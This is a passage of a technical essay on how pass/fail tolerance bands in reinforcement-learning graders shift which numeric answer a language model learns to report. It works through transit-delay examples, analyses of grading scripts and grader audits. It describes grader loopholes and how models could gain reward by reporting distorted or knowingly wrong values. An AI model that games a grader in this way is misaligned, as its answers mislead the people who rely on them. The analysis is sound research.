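# How tolerance bands in numeric rewards shift a model's point estimates

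## What a numeric grader does and what "best estimate" means

A numeric grader is a program that compares a language model's number with a reference answer and returns a reward. Most such graders accept any number close enough to the reference answer. For example, a model might read the first public notice of a train delay and predict how many minutes the delay will last. If the prediction is within 5 minutes of the actual length, the grader returns 1, and otherwise 0. Training on these rewards gradually makes the model favour numbers that tend to earn a 1. When the model is unsure how long the delay will last, those numbers can differ from anything a statistician would call its best estimate.

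Train delays are a real example. In *Do Math-Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?*, Fang, Zha and Di (2025) trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on New York transit authority alerts from a collection of 21,092 incidents. A typical alert reports that northbound R trains are late because of a mechanical problem at Elmhurst Avenue, with no indication of when service will return to normal. Some alerts include an end time, but only a planned one. In March 2023, the authority announced a roadwork detour at 1:08 a.m. and scheduled it to end at 5, but didn't give the all-clear until 9:23. The detour lasted 495 minutes instead of the planned 232. The reference answer for each incident is the time from its first alert to the alert that declares it over. This involves some guesswork, because Fang and colleagues had another language model identify the closing alert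 by majority vote over eight readings.

### From question to reward and back

This kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). "Verifiable" means that an ordinary program computes the reward, for instance by checking whether a maths answer matches the reference answer. The usual alternative is a second neural network trained on human preferences to score answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on RLVR, lists three advantages of using a program. It takes little compute, it returns the same score every time, and because the reward is a known computation, one can work out what it pushes the model towards. For a tolerance band, this is simple enough to work out with pencil and paper.

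One round of training on the R-train alert might go as follows (the minutes are invented):

1. The model receives the alert and an instruction to predict the total duration of the delay in minutes.
2. It writes several answers, with random sampling switched on so that they vary. Fang and colleagues drew eight. Say they come out as 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 30, 45 and 60.
3. A parser pulls the number out of each text. A text with no readable number earns nothing.
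4. The grader compares each number with the reference. The delay lasted 17 minutes, so only 15 and 20 fall within 5 minutes of it.
5. Those two answers earn 1 and the other six earn 0.
6. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the texts ending in 15 and 20 become more likely and the rest less likely.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm for the last step. GRPO takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average reward of all the answers to the same question, and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. It then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. The group's average serves as the estimate of how much reward a question normally yields, so developers don't need a separate network for that.

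In the example, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two hits score about +1.7 and the six misses about −0.6. Because the grader is pass/fail, the answer of 10 minutes, which missed by 7, gets the same −0.6 as the answer of 60, which missed by 43. If all eight answers had missed, every reward would have equalled the group average and the model would have learned nothing from the alert.

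Training on mathematics uses the same loop. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek drew 16 answers per question and required the final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could check it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits on how far the loop can move a model. The standard objective also penalises drift away from the starting model, and the update can only strengthen an answer that appears among the samples. The researchers tested the second limit by rewarding models for producing one particular film quotation. A model that began with about a 3.5% chance of producing it learned to do so after some 40 steps without progress, while a smaller one that began at about 0.5% never did.

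### Why one right answer still leaves a spread of possibilities

Once a delay ends, its length is fixed, so each alert has one reference answer and nothing about the grading is random. But many alerts that look alike to the model have different reference answers. In the New York data, half of the 7,548 incidents with mechanical causes were over within 9 minutes, but the longest lasted 3,752 minutes, more than two and a half days.

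The model uses the same parameters to answer every R-train alert, but the delays may last 6 minutes or 70. One incident may produce an update in favour of answering 15 and another an update against it, so training reflects the average of these updates. The average reward for answering $x$, over all the alerts that the model cannot tell apart, is the share of those delays that lasted within 5 minutes of $x$.

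Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested a small version of this situation. They generated 10,000 yes/no questions in 20 categories and assigned each a fixed answer at random, according to its category's rate of yeses. They then trained a toy model that could see only the category to state the probability of a yes, with a higher reward the more probability it gave to the recorded answer. Under three of the four training algorithms they tried, the stated probabilities settled close to each category's true rate, as averaging would predict. Standard GRPO instead pushed them to the lowest available probability for categories below one half and the highest for those above. Bereket and Leskovec attribute this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which gives different outcomes different weights, and removing the division fixed the problem. The averaging explanation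 therefore holds for the plain update but needs some care when applied to the common version that includes this division.

A model can be uncertain about an answer even when chance plays no part in it. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot zookeeper with a hand-drawn map that identifies the otter enclosure unambiguously. A robot that has trained in only a few zoos will still misread some new maps, so it is uncertain about the location even though the map determines it. They formalize this by starting with a prior over the environments the robot might be in and updating it on the training evidence. For a numeric question, the counterpart is the belief distribution, which gives each possible value of the reference answer the probability that the model's information supports.

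In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model three times for Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if the model knew it. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They argue that right-or-wrong scoring encourages guessing, because a guess is sometimes right and "I don't know" never earns a point. The transit grader likewise gives zero to a reply without a number, so a model scored this way does best to give some figure, however little evidence it has.

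The belief distribution is different from the spread of answers a model gives. After enough training, a model might answer "15" every time even though its information supports anything from 2 minutes to 2 hours. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) studied the spread of answers in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*. They had Llama-2-7B continue number series, drew 100 samples for each, and found that they could estimate the mean, median and width of those samples from the model's internal state before it had written a digit. The model's greedy answer, which it builds by taking the most likely next token at each step, was harder to recover than the mean or median. They suspect the greedy answer is a by-product of writing a number digit by digit and so not a direct function of the distribution. A single printed number is therefore weak evidence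 of what a model's information supports.

### Mean, median and mode

Suppose the information in an alert supports an exponential distribution of delays with a mean of 40 minutes. The density is

$$p(t) = \tfrac{1}{40}\,e^{-t/40},$$

which is highest at zero and falls steadily, and the chance that the delay outlasts $t$ minutes is $e^{-t/40}$.

The mean, 40 minutes, is the average length over many such delays. Only about 37% last longer than that, because a few very long ones pull the average up. The median is the length that half of the delays exceed. Setting $e^{-t/40} = 1/2$ gives $t = 40 \ln 2$, or about 27.7 minutes. The mode, where the density peaks, is 0.

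Real delays only roughly follow an exponential distribution. Signal and switch incidents come close, with a mean of 62.8 minutes, a median of 42.0 and a standard deviation of 67.0. An exponential distribution with the same mean would have a median of 43.5 and a standard deviation of 62.8. All incidents together are more skewed, with a mean of 42.6 minutes and a median of 13. The histograms for passenger incidents and mechanical faults peak between 5 and 15 minutes, whereas an exponential distribution peaks at zero.

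Which number is the best estimate depends on what it is for. An agency that wants the total minutes lost over a hundred such delays needs the mean, since multiplying the median by a hundred would fall short by almost a third. A passenger who wants a figure that the delay is as likely to exceed as not needs the median. The mode seems a poor choice for delays, but it is sensible for a birthday, because an average of several candidate dates isn't useful.

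Statisticians have long complained about this ambiguity. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) quotes a 2009 passage by Engelberg, Manski and Williams about forecasters of company profits, economic growth and temperature. People who use such forecasts sometimes presume that they are means, but the forecasters are asked only for their "best prediction", "without definition of the word 'best.'" Some may report a mean, others a median or a mode, and those who think errors in one direction are worse may shift their figure to avoid them.

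The choice of score can reverse a ranking. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price and compared a statistician, who knew the process and always reported the true mean for the day, with a pessimist who always reported 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts the statistician won clearly on squared error, 5.07 to 7.61, but the pessimist won narrowly on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97. The statistician lost on absolute error because she reported the mean, while the best forecast under that score is the median, which in this process is less than half as large. If the forecasts are of delays, for example, raising a forecast by one minute adds a minute of error for every delay shorter than the forecast and removes a minute for every longer one, so raising it stops reducing total error once half of the delays lie on each side. Squared error gives large misses more weight, which makes the mean the best forecast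 instead.

Gneiting advises either telling forecasters the score in advance or naming the feature of the distribution they should report (the target quantity) and using a consistent scoring function, which gives the best average score when they report that feature. The basic instruction in the transit experiment asks for the total duration in minutes and names no target. In one variant, Fang and colleagues supplied a table with the mean, median and quartiles for each type of incident but did not say which to report. Without a named target, the best estimate is whichever one the grader scores highest on average. RLVR resembles telling forecasters the score, except that the model learns it through thousands of rewards and nobody has to write it down.

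### The question, and five views of it

Graders differ in how close an answer must be to the reference. An absolute tolerance has a fixed width, such as 5 minutes either side of the reference. A relative tolerance grows with the size of the number, as in Python's isclose function, where a setting of 0.05 allows a gap of 5% of the larger value. Some graders give partial credit, a reward between 0 and 1 that falls as the error grows.

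When does the report that earns the most reward on average differ from every ordinary best estimate? It does so in the running example, where a band of 5 minutes either side pays best for a report of 5 minutes, which is neither the mean, the median nor the mode. How much this matters in practice depends on how wide real tolerances are compared with a model's uncertainty, and on whether training actually moves models to the best-paying answer. There are five views of the matter:

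1. A tolerance only forgives rounding. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025), for instance, adds one to a grader for medical calculations to absorb small discrepancies from multi-step arithmetic.
2. A tolerance changes which answer pays best, because an unsure model collects the most reward by placing the band over the most crowded stretch of its belief distribution.
3. Landing within the tolerance is the real goal, so if a dispatcher can use any forecast that is right to within 5 minutes, the answer most likely to be that close is the one to give.
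4. Near misses should earn partial credit, which improved accuracy in the transit experiment and which *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) interprets as the chance of passing a pass/fail grader with a randomly chosen tolerance.
5. Developers should name the quantity they want and score that, or else score a whole distribution, as *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) does by rewarding several predictions for the same input jointly.

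## The case that a tolerance only forgives rounding

Most mathematics problems have one right answer and many ways of writing it. If the answer is one third, a model may write 1/3, 0.3333 or 0.33333333, and a grader that compares text character by character passes only the version that matches the reference answer. On the first of the five views, a numeric tolerance exists only to fix this problem. It keeps a correct calculation from failing over its last few decimal places and doesn't affect which number a model should report.

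A model that can compute the answer has nearly all of its belief distribution on a single value, so reporting that value earns the reward almost every time. A tolerance band of one part in ten thousand around that value gives the model nothing more to gain.

The argument extends to many models that can't compute the answer. Suppose a model has narrowed a counting problem down to 42, with probability 0.6, and 84, with probability 0.4, because it isn't sure whether to count each pair once or twice. Exact matching pays best for 42. So does a tolerance of one part in ten thousand, because no single number is that close to both candidates. The mean, 58.8, earns nothing either way. In general, let $\tau$ be the relative tolerance set in Python's isclose function. One report can then satisfy two positive candidates $a < b$ only if

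$$\frac{b}{a} \le \frac{1}{(1-\tau)^2} \approx 1 + 2\tau.$$

With $\tau = 10^{-4}$, a band can contain two candidates only if they agree to within about 0.02%. Dropped signs, wrong formulas and missed cases usually change an answer by far more than that. When they do, each band contains at most one candidate, so the best report is the same as under exact matching.

Rounding a number to $d$ significant figures changes it by at most $5 \times 10^{-d}$ of its size, which is 0.5% for three figures, 0.05% for four and 0.005% for five. A relative tolerance of $10^{-4}$, or 0.01%, therefore always covers rounding to five figures but only sometimes covers rounding to four. The table applies two common tolerances to a few pairs, treating fractions as already converted to decimals.

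| True answer | Model's answer | Gap | Passes at $10^{-4}$ | Passes at $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.1% | no | no |
| 1/3 | 0.3333 | 0.01% | yes | no |
| 1/3 | 0.333333 | 0.0001% | yes | yes |
| π | 3.142 | 0.013% | no | no |
| π | 3.1416 | 0.0002% | yes | no |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 0.01% | yes | no |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 | 0.0001% | yes | yes |

The textbook case of 0.3333 barely passes. It falls short of one third by exactly one ten-thousandth of one third, and isclose accepts a gap equal to the limit. The first five rows are about rounding, and if anything they make the usual tolerances look strict. Rounding doesn't explain the last two rows, since nobody gets 10,001 by rounding 10,000.

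### What the graders do with a number

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of grading errors in RLVR, divides a mathematics grader's work into extracting the final answer, putting it into a standard form and testing whether it is equivalent to the reference. The test may use string rules, a numeric tolerance or symbolic algebra.

Some training rewards only compare answers as strings, with no numeric tolerance. *Implement Reward Function for Dataset*, a documentation page for the popular reinforcement learning library verl, describes one for GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The reward function extracts the final answer after four hash signs and gives 1 for an exact match, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 for anything else. GSM8K's answers are whole numbers, so the lack of a tolerance does little harm.

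The grading script for Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematics models that Alibaba released in 2024, combines all three tests. Many other projects have copied it. The copy that Ant Group (2025) keeps in AReaL, its system for reinforcement learning, works like this:

1. It takes the text inside the answer's last box and strips out spaces, units, dollar signs and percent signs.
2. If the result matches the reference as a string, the answer passes.
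3. If both are plain numbers, the script calls isclose with a relative tolerance of $10^{-4}$. The verdict is final either way, so two plain numbers never reach the later steps.
4. If either one is something more complicated, the script compares intervals and matrices entry by entry and rearranges equations into a common form.
5. Finally, it passes both expressions to SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The answer passes if the two are algebraically equal, or if their numerical values lie within the same $10^{-4}$.

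An answer of 0.3333 is accepted at step 5 when the reference is 1/3, because the script doesn't parse a fraction as a plain number.

Alibaba wrote this code to evaluate finished models, but other developers have turned it into a training reward, so a tolerance chosen for scoring a benchmark can affect what a model learns. Agentscope-ai's training library includes the module *trinity.common.rewards.qwen25_eval* among its reward functions, and the documentation describes it as a simplified version of the official evaluation code. In Huawei's MindSpeed-RL, the *rule verifier* file imports the function math_equal from an evaluation toolkit and converts its result into a reward. The reward is 1 for a match, −0.5 for a wrong boxed answer, and −1 for a reply without a boxed answer.

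*Equivalence Match*, part of NVIDIA's guide for its NeMo Gym library of training environments, recommends starting with the narrowest rule that accepts every valid answer. It suggests exact matching for multiple-choice letters, then matching after removing irrelevant formatting, then a numeric tolerance for floating-point results, then symbolic algebra. A graded similarity score comes last, and only for tasks where correctness is a matter of degree. The numeric example uses a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, and the guide says to choose tolerances from the task's units and expected precision, "not as a universal constant."

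The example shows why that advice matters. It sets both a relative and an absolute tolerance of $10^{-6}$, and passes an answer that satisfies either. The absolute tolerance is useful when the reference is 0, because any percentage of 0 is 0 and a relative tolerance alone would reject 0.0000000001. But it also lets 0 pass for every reference smaller than a millionth, which would be a poor way to grade questions about very small quantities. The same step can't handle 1/3, because Python's float function doesn't read fractions, so a developer who expects fractions also needs the symbolic rule.

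For the symbolic rule, NVIDIA uses math-verify, a library from the company Hugging Face. The library's introduction, *Math-Verify*, describes it as a system for evaluating language models' mathematical answers. But the NeMo Gym example uses its score as the reward, and MindSpeed-RL also offers it as a reward.

One training experiment fits the view that grading details hardly matter for numeric answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared models trained with a rule-based grader to models trained with a language model grader. The choice of grader made little difference on a dataset of mathematics competition problems with many numeric answers, but a strong language model grader helped a good deal when answers were harder to check. This evidence is indirect because the experiment changed the kind of grader, not the width of a tolerance.

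### Two rules that go beyond rounding

AceMath, another family of mathematics models from 2024, has an evaluation script adapted from the Qwen2.5-Math code. Two rules in the script's code accept answers that rounding could not explain, although no published experiment seems to have measured how often they apply.

The first rule comes from the original script, and Ant Group's copy has it too. When both answers are plain numbers, the script accepts the model's number if it matches the reference, the reference divided by 100, or the reference multiplied by 100. This is presumably for percentages, so that 0.25 and 25 both pass when the answer is 25%. But the script applies the rule to every numeric question by default, so if the right answer is 12 apples, 1,200 and 0.12 also pass.

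Accepting answers that are off by a factor of 100 can change which answer is rewarded most often, even though each of the three accepted bands is as narrow as before. Suppose a model gives probability 0.4 to an answer of 30, 0.35 to 12 and 0.25 to 1,200, where the last two differ only in whether the answer should be in dollars or cents. Under exact matching, 30 is rewarded most often, at 40% of the time. Under the factor-of-100 rule, 12 passes whether the reference is 12 or 1,200, so it is rewarded 60% of the time.

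The second rule appears in AceMath's version but not in Ant Group's. Before the script applies the $10^{-4}$ tolerance, it rounds any number below 1 to two significant figures and passes the answer if the rounded versions match. Both 0.326 and 0.334 round to 0.33, so they match despite a gap of about 2.4%. But 0.334 and 0.336, which are much closer together, round to 0.33 and 0.34 and fail. Depending on the leading digits, the rule allows between 0.5% and 5% on either side of a rounded value, which is at least 50 times the tolerance the script applies to larger numbers.

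The code applies the rule to any number less than 1, which includes every negative number as well as the small decimals, such as probabilities, that the rule seems meant for. It therefore rounds −1234 and −1180 to two figures, gets −1200 for both and treats them as equal. The positive numbers 1234 and 1180 skip the rounding and fail, because they differ by 4.4%. The same mistake can therefore pass or fail depending on the sign of the answer.

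It isn't clear whether the two-figure rule has ever been used as a training reward. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes training models with a reward of 1 or 0 from a SymPy-based function "following the approach of AceMath." The description specifies software versions and the extraction of boxed answers but doesn't mention rounding.

### Off-by-one answers above 10,000

Even the plain $10^{-4}$ tolerance accepts some wrong answers. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured this by testing graders directly instead of the models they grade. Xin took 4,990 reference answers, about 2,000 of them synthetic, and rewrote them with 43 transformations. Some preserve an answer's meaning by construction, such as adding a full stop, and others change it, such as adding 1, so whether a grader should accept the result is known without a human or a stronger model judging it. Four graders produced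 307,420 verdicts: two configurations of math-verify, a string-based grader descended from DeepSeek's mathematics code, and a cascade that tries a string match, then a relative tolerance of $10^{-4}$, then SymPy. The cascade has the same basic stages and tolerance as the Qwen2.5-Math script.

Three of the graders rejected every answer that was off by one. The cascade rejected all 1,081 such answers when the reference was below 10,000, but wrongly accepted all 206 when it was 10,000 or more. Its overall error rate of 16% on these answers obscures this split.

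The line falls where simple arithmetic puts it. An error of 1 in a reference answer of $N$ is a relative error of about $1/N$, so it fits inside the tolerance once

$$\frac{1}{N} \le \tau, \quad\text{or}\quad N \ge \frac{1}{\tau}.$$

For $\tau = 10^{-4}$, the threshold is 10,000. Tightening the tolerance to $10^{-6}$ only raises it to a million. Above the threshold, the band keeps growing. With a reference of one million, a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ accepts every whole number within 100 of it, including about 200 wrong answers.

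Off-by-one mistakes are common in counting problems, where it's easy to include an endpoint twice or leave it out. A model that counts 12,651 arrangements instead of 12,650 would get full marks from the cascade. This weakens the rounding view less than it might seem, because the correct answer also gets full marks, so a model that can count properly gains no reward by reporting anything else. The only change is that the grader no longer distinguishes correct answers from nearly correct ones. Xin ran no training, so the audit doesn't measure how much this affects a model learning from such rewards.

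The people maintaining these scripts have known about the problem for some time. In Ant Group's copy of the Qwen code, someone warned in a comment beside the numeric test that relative tolerance has a "significant impact" on results for GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers. A few disabled lines below the comment would round the model's answer before comparing it with the reference. If the reference is a whole number, they would round the answer to the nearest whole number and require the two to be equal. If it is a decimal, they would round the answer to the same number of decimal places.

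The disabled lines come close to what defenders of the view would ask for, a tolerance that forgives only rounding. They would reject 10,001 when the answer is 10,000, but they would still accept 41.6 people when the answer is 42. A stricter version would check that the model's number is whole before comparing it.

Defenders can also argue that the other oddities are faults in particular settings, which can be fixed without giving up tolerances. Developers can restrict the factor of 100 to questions about percentages, and the two-figure rule would treat −1234 and 1234 alike if it ignored the sign when checking a number's size. Three of Xin's four graders already reject all the off-by-one answers.

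Decimals are harder to fix, because a tighter tolerance also rejects more correct answers that have been rounded. At $10^{-6}$, a model that correctly works out 1/3 and writes 0.3333 gets no reward. No single tolerance suits both exact counts and rough decimals. Following NVIDIA's advice to set tolerances by task would therefore mean stating in the question how many figures the answer needs, and grading to that precision.

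### Correct answers that strict graders reject

Making every rule stricter to avoid accepting wrong answers also leads a grader to reject more correct ones, and there is good evidence that this problem is large. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model write four answers to each of over 250,000 problems. Prime Verifier, a popular rule-based grader, rejected 226,000 answers that were properly boxed, of which 87,000, or 38.5%, were correct. Xu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if two other language models both judged it correct, and when they checked 200 of those answers by hand, they disagreed with the models on one.

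Such errors also slow down learning, since a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question when the grader marks all its sampled answers wrong. Early in one training run, Prime Verifier found no correct answer among the samples for about half of the questions. When language models rechecked the same samples, that figure fell to 35%. So for roughly one question in seven, the model had produced a right answer and the grader had rejected it. Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, TinyV, to recheck rejected answers. Using it in training raised pass rates by up to 10% on mathematics benchmarks.

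Strict graders distort evaluations as well. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) graded the same set of Qwen3-8B answers, eight attempts at each of 500 problems, in two ways. The model scored 78.15% with string comparison and 96.35% with math-verify. String comparison rejected correct answers such as 0.5 for 1/2 and $2\sqrt{2}$ for $\sqrt{8}$.

The 0.5 example supports the view because a numerical comparison accepts a correct answer that would otherwise be rejected. But most wrong rejections have little to do with numerical precision. In the TinyV study, the leading cause was ordinary words in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation, such as writing an interval as an inequality. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) adds units as a cause, since a grader that relies on handwritten rules may fail to interpret "3 hours." *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025)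 describes a script that rejects $f(x) = 2x$ because the model's answer was in a box and the reference was not.

Xin's audit found even more trivial failures. In its default configuration, Math-verify accepted only 79.9% of rewritten answers that were correct by construction, and whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures. For example, the library accepts one half as a LaTeX fraction but rejects the same fraction followed by a full stop.

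A wider numeric tolerance wouldn't help with any of these answers, because the grader fails before it has two numbers to compare. Developers can therefore loosen how a grader reads answers while keeping its numerical comparison tight. The cascade in Xin's audit shows that the two are separate. It failed on correct answers only when it crashed or otherwise couldn't read them, and its only wrong verdicts in the off-by-one test came from the tolerance.

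So for questions with an exact answer, the rounding view describes well what a tolerance should do, and the exceptions in real graders look fixable. We can also tell whether a tolerance does more than allow for rounding by comparing its width with the rounding error it could plausibly be meant to cover. For a number requested to three significant figures, that error is at most 0.5%. For the length of a train delay, which the transit authority's alerts record to the minute, it is about a minute. A grader that accepts any prediction within 5 minutes allows for the model not knowing how long the delay will last.

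## The case that a tolerance changes which answer pays best

When a grader accepts any prediction within 5 minutes of the actual delay, a prediction of 20 minutes earns the reward for every delay from 15 to 25 minutes. The prediction most likely to earn the reward is therefore the midpoint of the 10-minute window that contains the most probability in the model's belief distribution.

This argument is mathematical, and most of it predates language models. The numbers below are new calculations from hypothetical beliefs, except where a source is cited.

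### Where to place the window

Let $F(y)$ be the probability, under the belief distribution, that the reference answer is at most $y$, and let $f$ be the density. Let $t$ be the half-width of an absolute tolerance band, so that $t = 5$ in the train example. The hit probability of a report $x$ is the probability that lies between $x - t$ and $x + t$:

$$H(x) = F(x+t) - F(x-t).$$

Suppose the report goes up slightly. The window takes in a thin strip of values at its upper end and drops an equally thin strip at its lower end. If the density is higher at the upper end, the window gains more than it loses, and the hit probability rises. In symbols,

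$$H'(x) = f(x+t) - f(x-t).$$

For a smooth density, the best report is therefore one where the density is equal at both ends of the window. The worst report in a dip between two humps also meets that condition, so if several reports meet it, we have to compare their hit probabilities. If the density jumps, as an exponential density does at zero, the best window may start at the jump and have unequal densities at its ends.

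Under pass/fail scoring, the best report is the midpoint of the modal interval, which is the interval of a given length that contains the most probability. Gneiting credits this result to a 1967 book by Ferguson and presents it as the rigorous version of the looser claim that pass/fail scoring rewards the mode. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, proved a converse. Over a broad class of distributions, the pass/fail score is essentially the only one that always makes this midpoint the best report. The exceptions are trivial variations, such as awarding 10 points for a hit instead of 1. So a developer who gives a reward of 1 inside a band and 0 outside it is rewarding the midpoint of the modal interval, regardless of the prompt's instructions.

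The looser claim is nearly right for narrow bands. If the density has a single peak, the best window has to include it, so the best report is never more than $t$ from the mode. With a 5-minute tolerance, for example, the best report is within 5 minutes of the peak, however far away the mean and median are. As the band narrows, the best report normally converges on the mode. When the answers are whole numbers and $t$ is below one half, the best report is exactly the mode, because no window can hold more than one value.

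The best report normally approaches the mode as the tolerance window shrinks, but Bassett and Deride (2016) constructed an exception in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators*. Their density has a sharp spike of height 1 at zero and a flat-topped block just above each positive whole number $n$. The blocks get narrower and taller as $n$ grows, with a width of about $2^{-n}$ and a height of $1 - 2^{-n}$. The mode is 0, but the density falls so steeply around it that a window 0.01 wide captures only 0.93% of the probability. The same window over the block at 6 captures 0.98%. As the window shrinks, the best report moves to blocks farther and farther from zero and never approaches the mode. Bassett and Deride restored the usual rule by adding a condition on the regions where the density exceeds a given height. A person's belief about a train delay is unlikely to resemble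 their example.

### Beliefs that a tolerance leaves alone

A tolerance does not change the best report if the density is symmetric around a single peak. A window centred on the peak has equal density at its two ends, so the best report is the peak itself, which is also the mean and the median. For example, if a model's forecast for a delay is a bell curve centred on 40 minutes, with an error of 10 minutes either way, the best report is 40 whether the tolerance is 1 minute or 30. Gneiting quotes a 1969 theorem by Granger that extends this result to any score that treats overshooting and undershooting alike and is best at zero error.

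If a model's beliefs are symmetric but have two peaks, a tolerance can make the mean a poor report. Suppose a model thinks that a delay will last about 20 minutes if a repair crew is already on site and about 60 if it isn't, and considers the two equally likely. The mean is 40, but with a 5-minute tolerance, a report of 40 never earns the reward, while 20 and 60 each earn it half the time. Under squared error, 40 would still be the best report. Granger proved that symmetry is enough, even without a single peak, if the penalty is convex, meaning roughly that each extra minute of error adds at least as much penalty as the one before. A pass/fail penalty isn't convex, because once a report has missed by more than 5 minutes, further error adds no penalty.

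The shift depends on the shape of the model's belief as well as its width. A symmetric, single-peaked belief gives the model no incentive to shift its answer, even if it is very unsure, but a moderately unsure model may have a large incentive to do so if its belief is lopsided.

### The delay example

Delays are lopsided. Take the exponential belief from the first section, with a mean of 40 minutes, a median of 27.7 and a mode of 0. Its density falls from the start, so raising the report above 5 always swaps a more crowded strip for a less crowded one. Below 5, part of the window covers negative delays, which never happen. The best report is therefore exactly 5, with a window from 0 to 10 minutes:

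$$H(5) = 1 - e^{-10/40} \approx 0.221.$$

For any report $x$ of 5 minutes or more, the hit probability is

$$H(x) = e^{-(x-5)/40} - e^{-(x+5)/40}.$$

Reporting the median earns the reward 12.5% of the time, and reporting the mean earns it 9.2% of the time. Reporting the mode earns it 11.8% of the time, because half of the mode's tolerance window lies below zero. A model that switches from reporting the median to 5 minutes collects about 77% more reward.

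The switch makes the forecast worse by most other measures. In 88% of cases, the delay is longer than the 5 minutes reported. The average error rises from 27.7 minutes to 35.6. An agency that adds up a hundred such forecasts to estimate the total time lost would get 500 minutes, when the expected total is 4,000.

Changing the tolerance changes the best report, even though the belief stays the same:

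| Tolerance (minutes either side) | Best report | Hit probability of best report | Of the median, 27.7 | Of the mean, 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.9% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 22.1% | 12.5% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 20 | 63.2% | 52.1% | 38.3% |
| 40 | 40 | 86.5% | 81.6% | 86.5% |

For an exponential belief, the report with the highest expected reward always equals the half-width of the band. It matches the mean when the half-width is 40 minutes only because the mean happens to be 40 minutes too. If a developer relaxes the tolerance from 5 minutes to 20, perhaps to make rewards more frequent early in training, the best report also rises from 5 minutes to 20.

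The top row counts against the view that a tolerance only forgives rounding. Tightening the band makes every reward rarer, but it also makes the best report, which is low, more attractive relative to the median. While the band is narrow enough for the median's window to stay above zero, the best report's hit probability is $2e^{-t/40}$ times the median's, and that factor grows towards 2 as $t$ shrinks. Even exact matching, which has no tolerance, would favour the most common length of delay over the mean or the median. The rounding view still holds for questions where the model can compute the answer.

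The distributions for passenger incidents and mechanical faults in New York peak above zero, so with a 5-minute band the best estimate to report for them would be near that peak. This is close to the median for all incidents but far below the mean.

### An answer the model knows is wrong

A tolerance can also reward a number to which the model assigns zero probability. Suppose one step in a calculation is uncertain, and the model assigns a 90% probability to 100 and a 10% probability to 108. The grader allows an error of 5% of the reference, so it accepts 95 to 105 if the reference is 100 and 102.6 to 113.4 if the reference is 108. Any number from 102.6 to 105 passes in both cases, so an answer of 104 always earns the reward, while an answer of 100 earns it 90% of the time.

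The mode and the median are both 100 and the mean is 100.8, so none of them is in the overlap. The condition for an overlap is almost the same as for isclose. When the tolerance $\tau$ is measured against the reference, the highest report that passes for the smaller candidate $a$ is $a(1+\tau)$, and the lowest that passes for the larger candidate $b$ is $b(1-\tau)$. One report can satisfy both if the second number is no larger than the first, which means

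$$\frac{b}{a} \le \frac{1+\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

With a 5% tolerance, one answer can pass for two candidate values that differ by up to 10.5%, compared with about 2% for a 1% tolerance. The grader in *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* allows 1% on formula-based tasks such as dosage conversions, so a model whose candidates are 100 mg and 102 mg could report 101 mg and pass whichever is correct. The much narrower tolerances common in mathematics graders rarely allow an intermediate answer to pass for both candidates.

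The direction of the incentive depends on how far apart the candidates are, not on their probabilities. If the model gave 108 only one chance in a thousand, 104 would still be more likely than 100 to earn the reward, although by just a tenth of a percentage point. The strength of the incentive depends on how much probability the model gives to answers other than its favourite.

With three candidates, the best report can be one that fails if the most likely value is correct. Say the model gives 100 a 40% chance and 112 and 118 a 30% chance each. Under exact matching, 100 is the best report. With a 5% tolerance, a report of 115 passes for both 112 and 118, so it earns the reward 60% of the time. No report passes for both 100 and either of the others, because they are too far apart.

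Other scores can also reward impossible values. Under squared error, the mean earns the best expected score, and in the first example the model is just as certain that the mean, 100.8, is wrong. But the mean depends on the probabilities. It would be 104 if the candidates were equally likely and 107.2 if the odds were reversed, so someone who knows that a number is a mean can learn something about the odds from it. Under a tolerance, every number in the overlap earns the same reward whatever the odds, so a reader can't tell from a report of 104 which candidate the model favours.

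### Relative tolerances

The delay example used an absolute tolerance, while the candidates used a relative one. When the model's belief is skewed, the choice between absolute and relative tolerance can matter more than the width of the band.

A relative tolerance measured against a positive reference accepts a report $x$ when $|x - y| \le \tau y$. Solving for the reference answer $y$ gives the window that the report covers:

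$$\frac{x}{1+\tau} \le y \le \frac{x}{1-\tau}.$$

This window gets wider as the report gets larger. At 5%, a report of 40 covers references from about 38 to 42, and a report of 400 covers those from about 381 to 421. On a logarithmic scale, however, the window runs from $\ln x - \ln(1+\tau)$ to $\ln x - \ln(1-\tau)$, and its length is

$$\ln\frac{1+\tau}{1-\tau} \approx 2\tau$$

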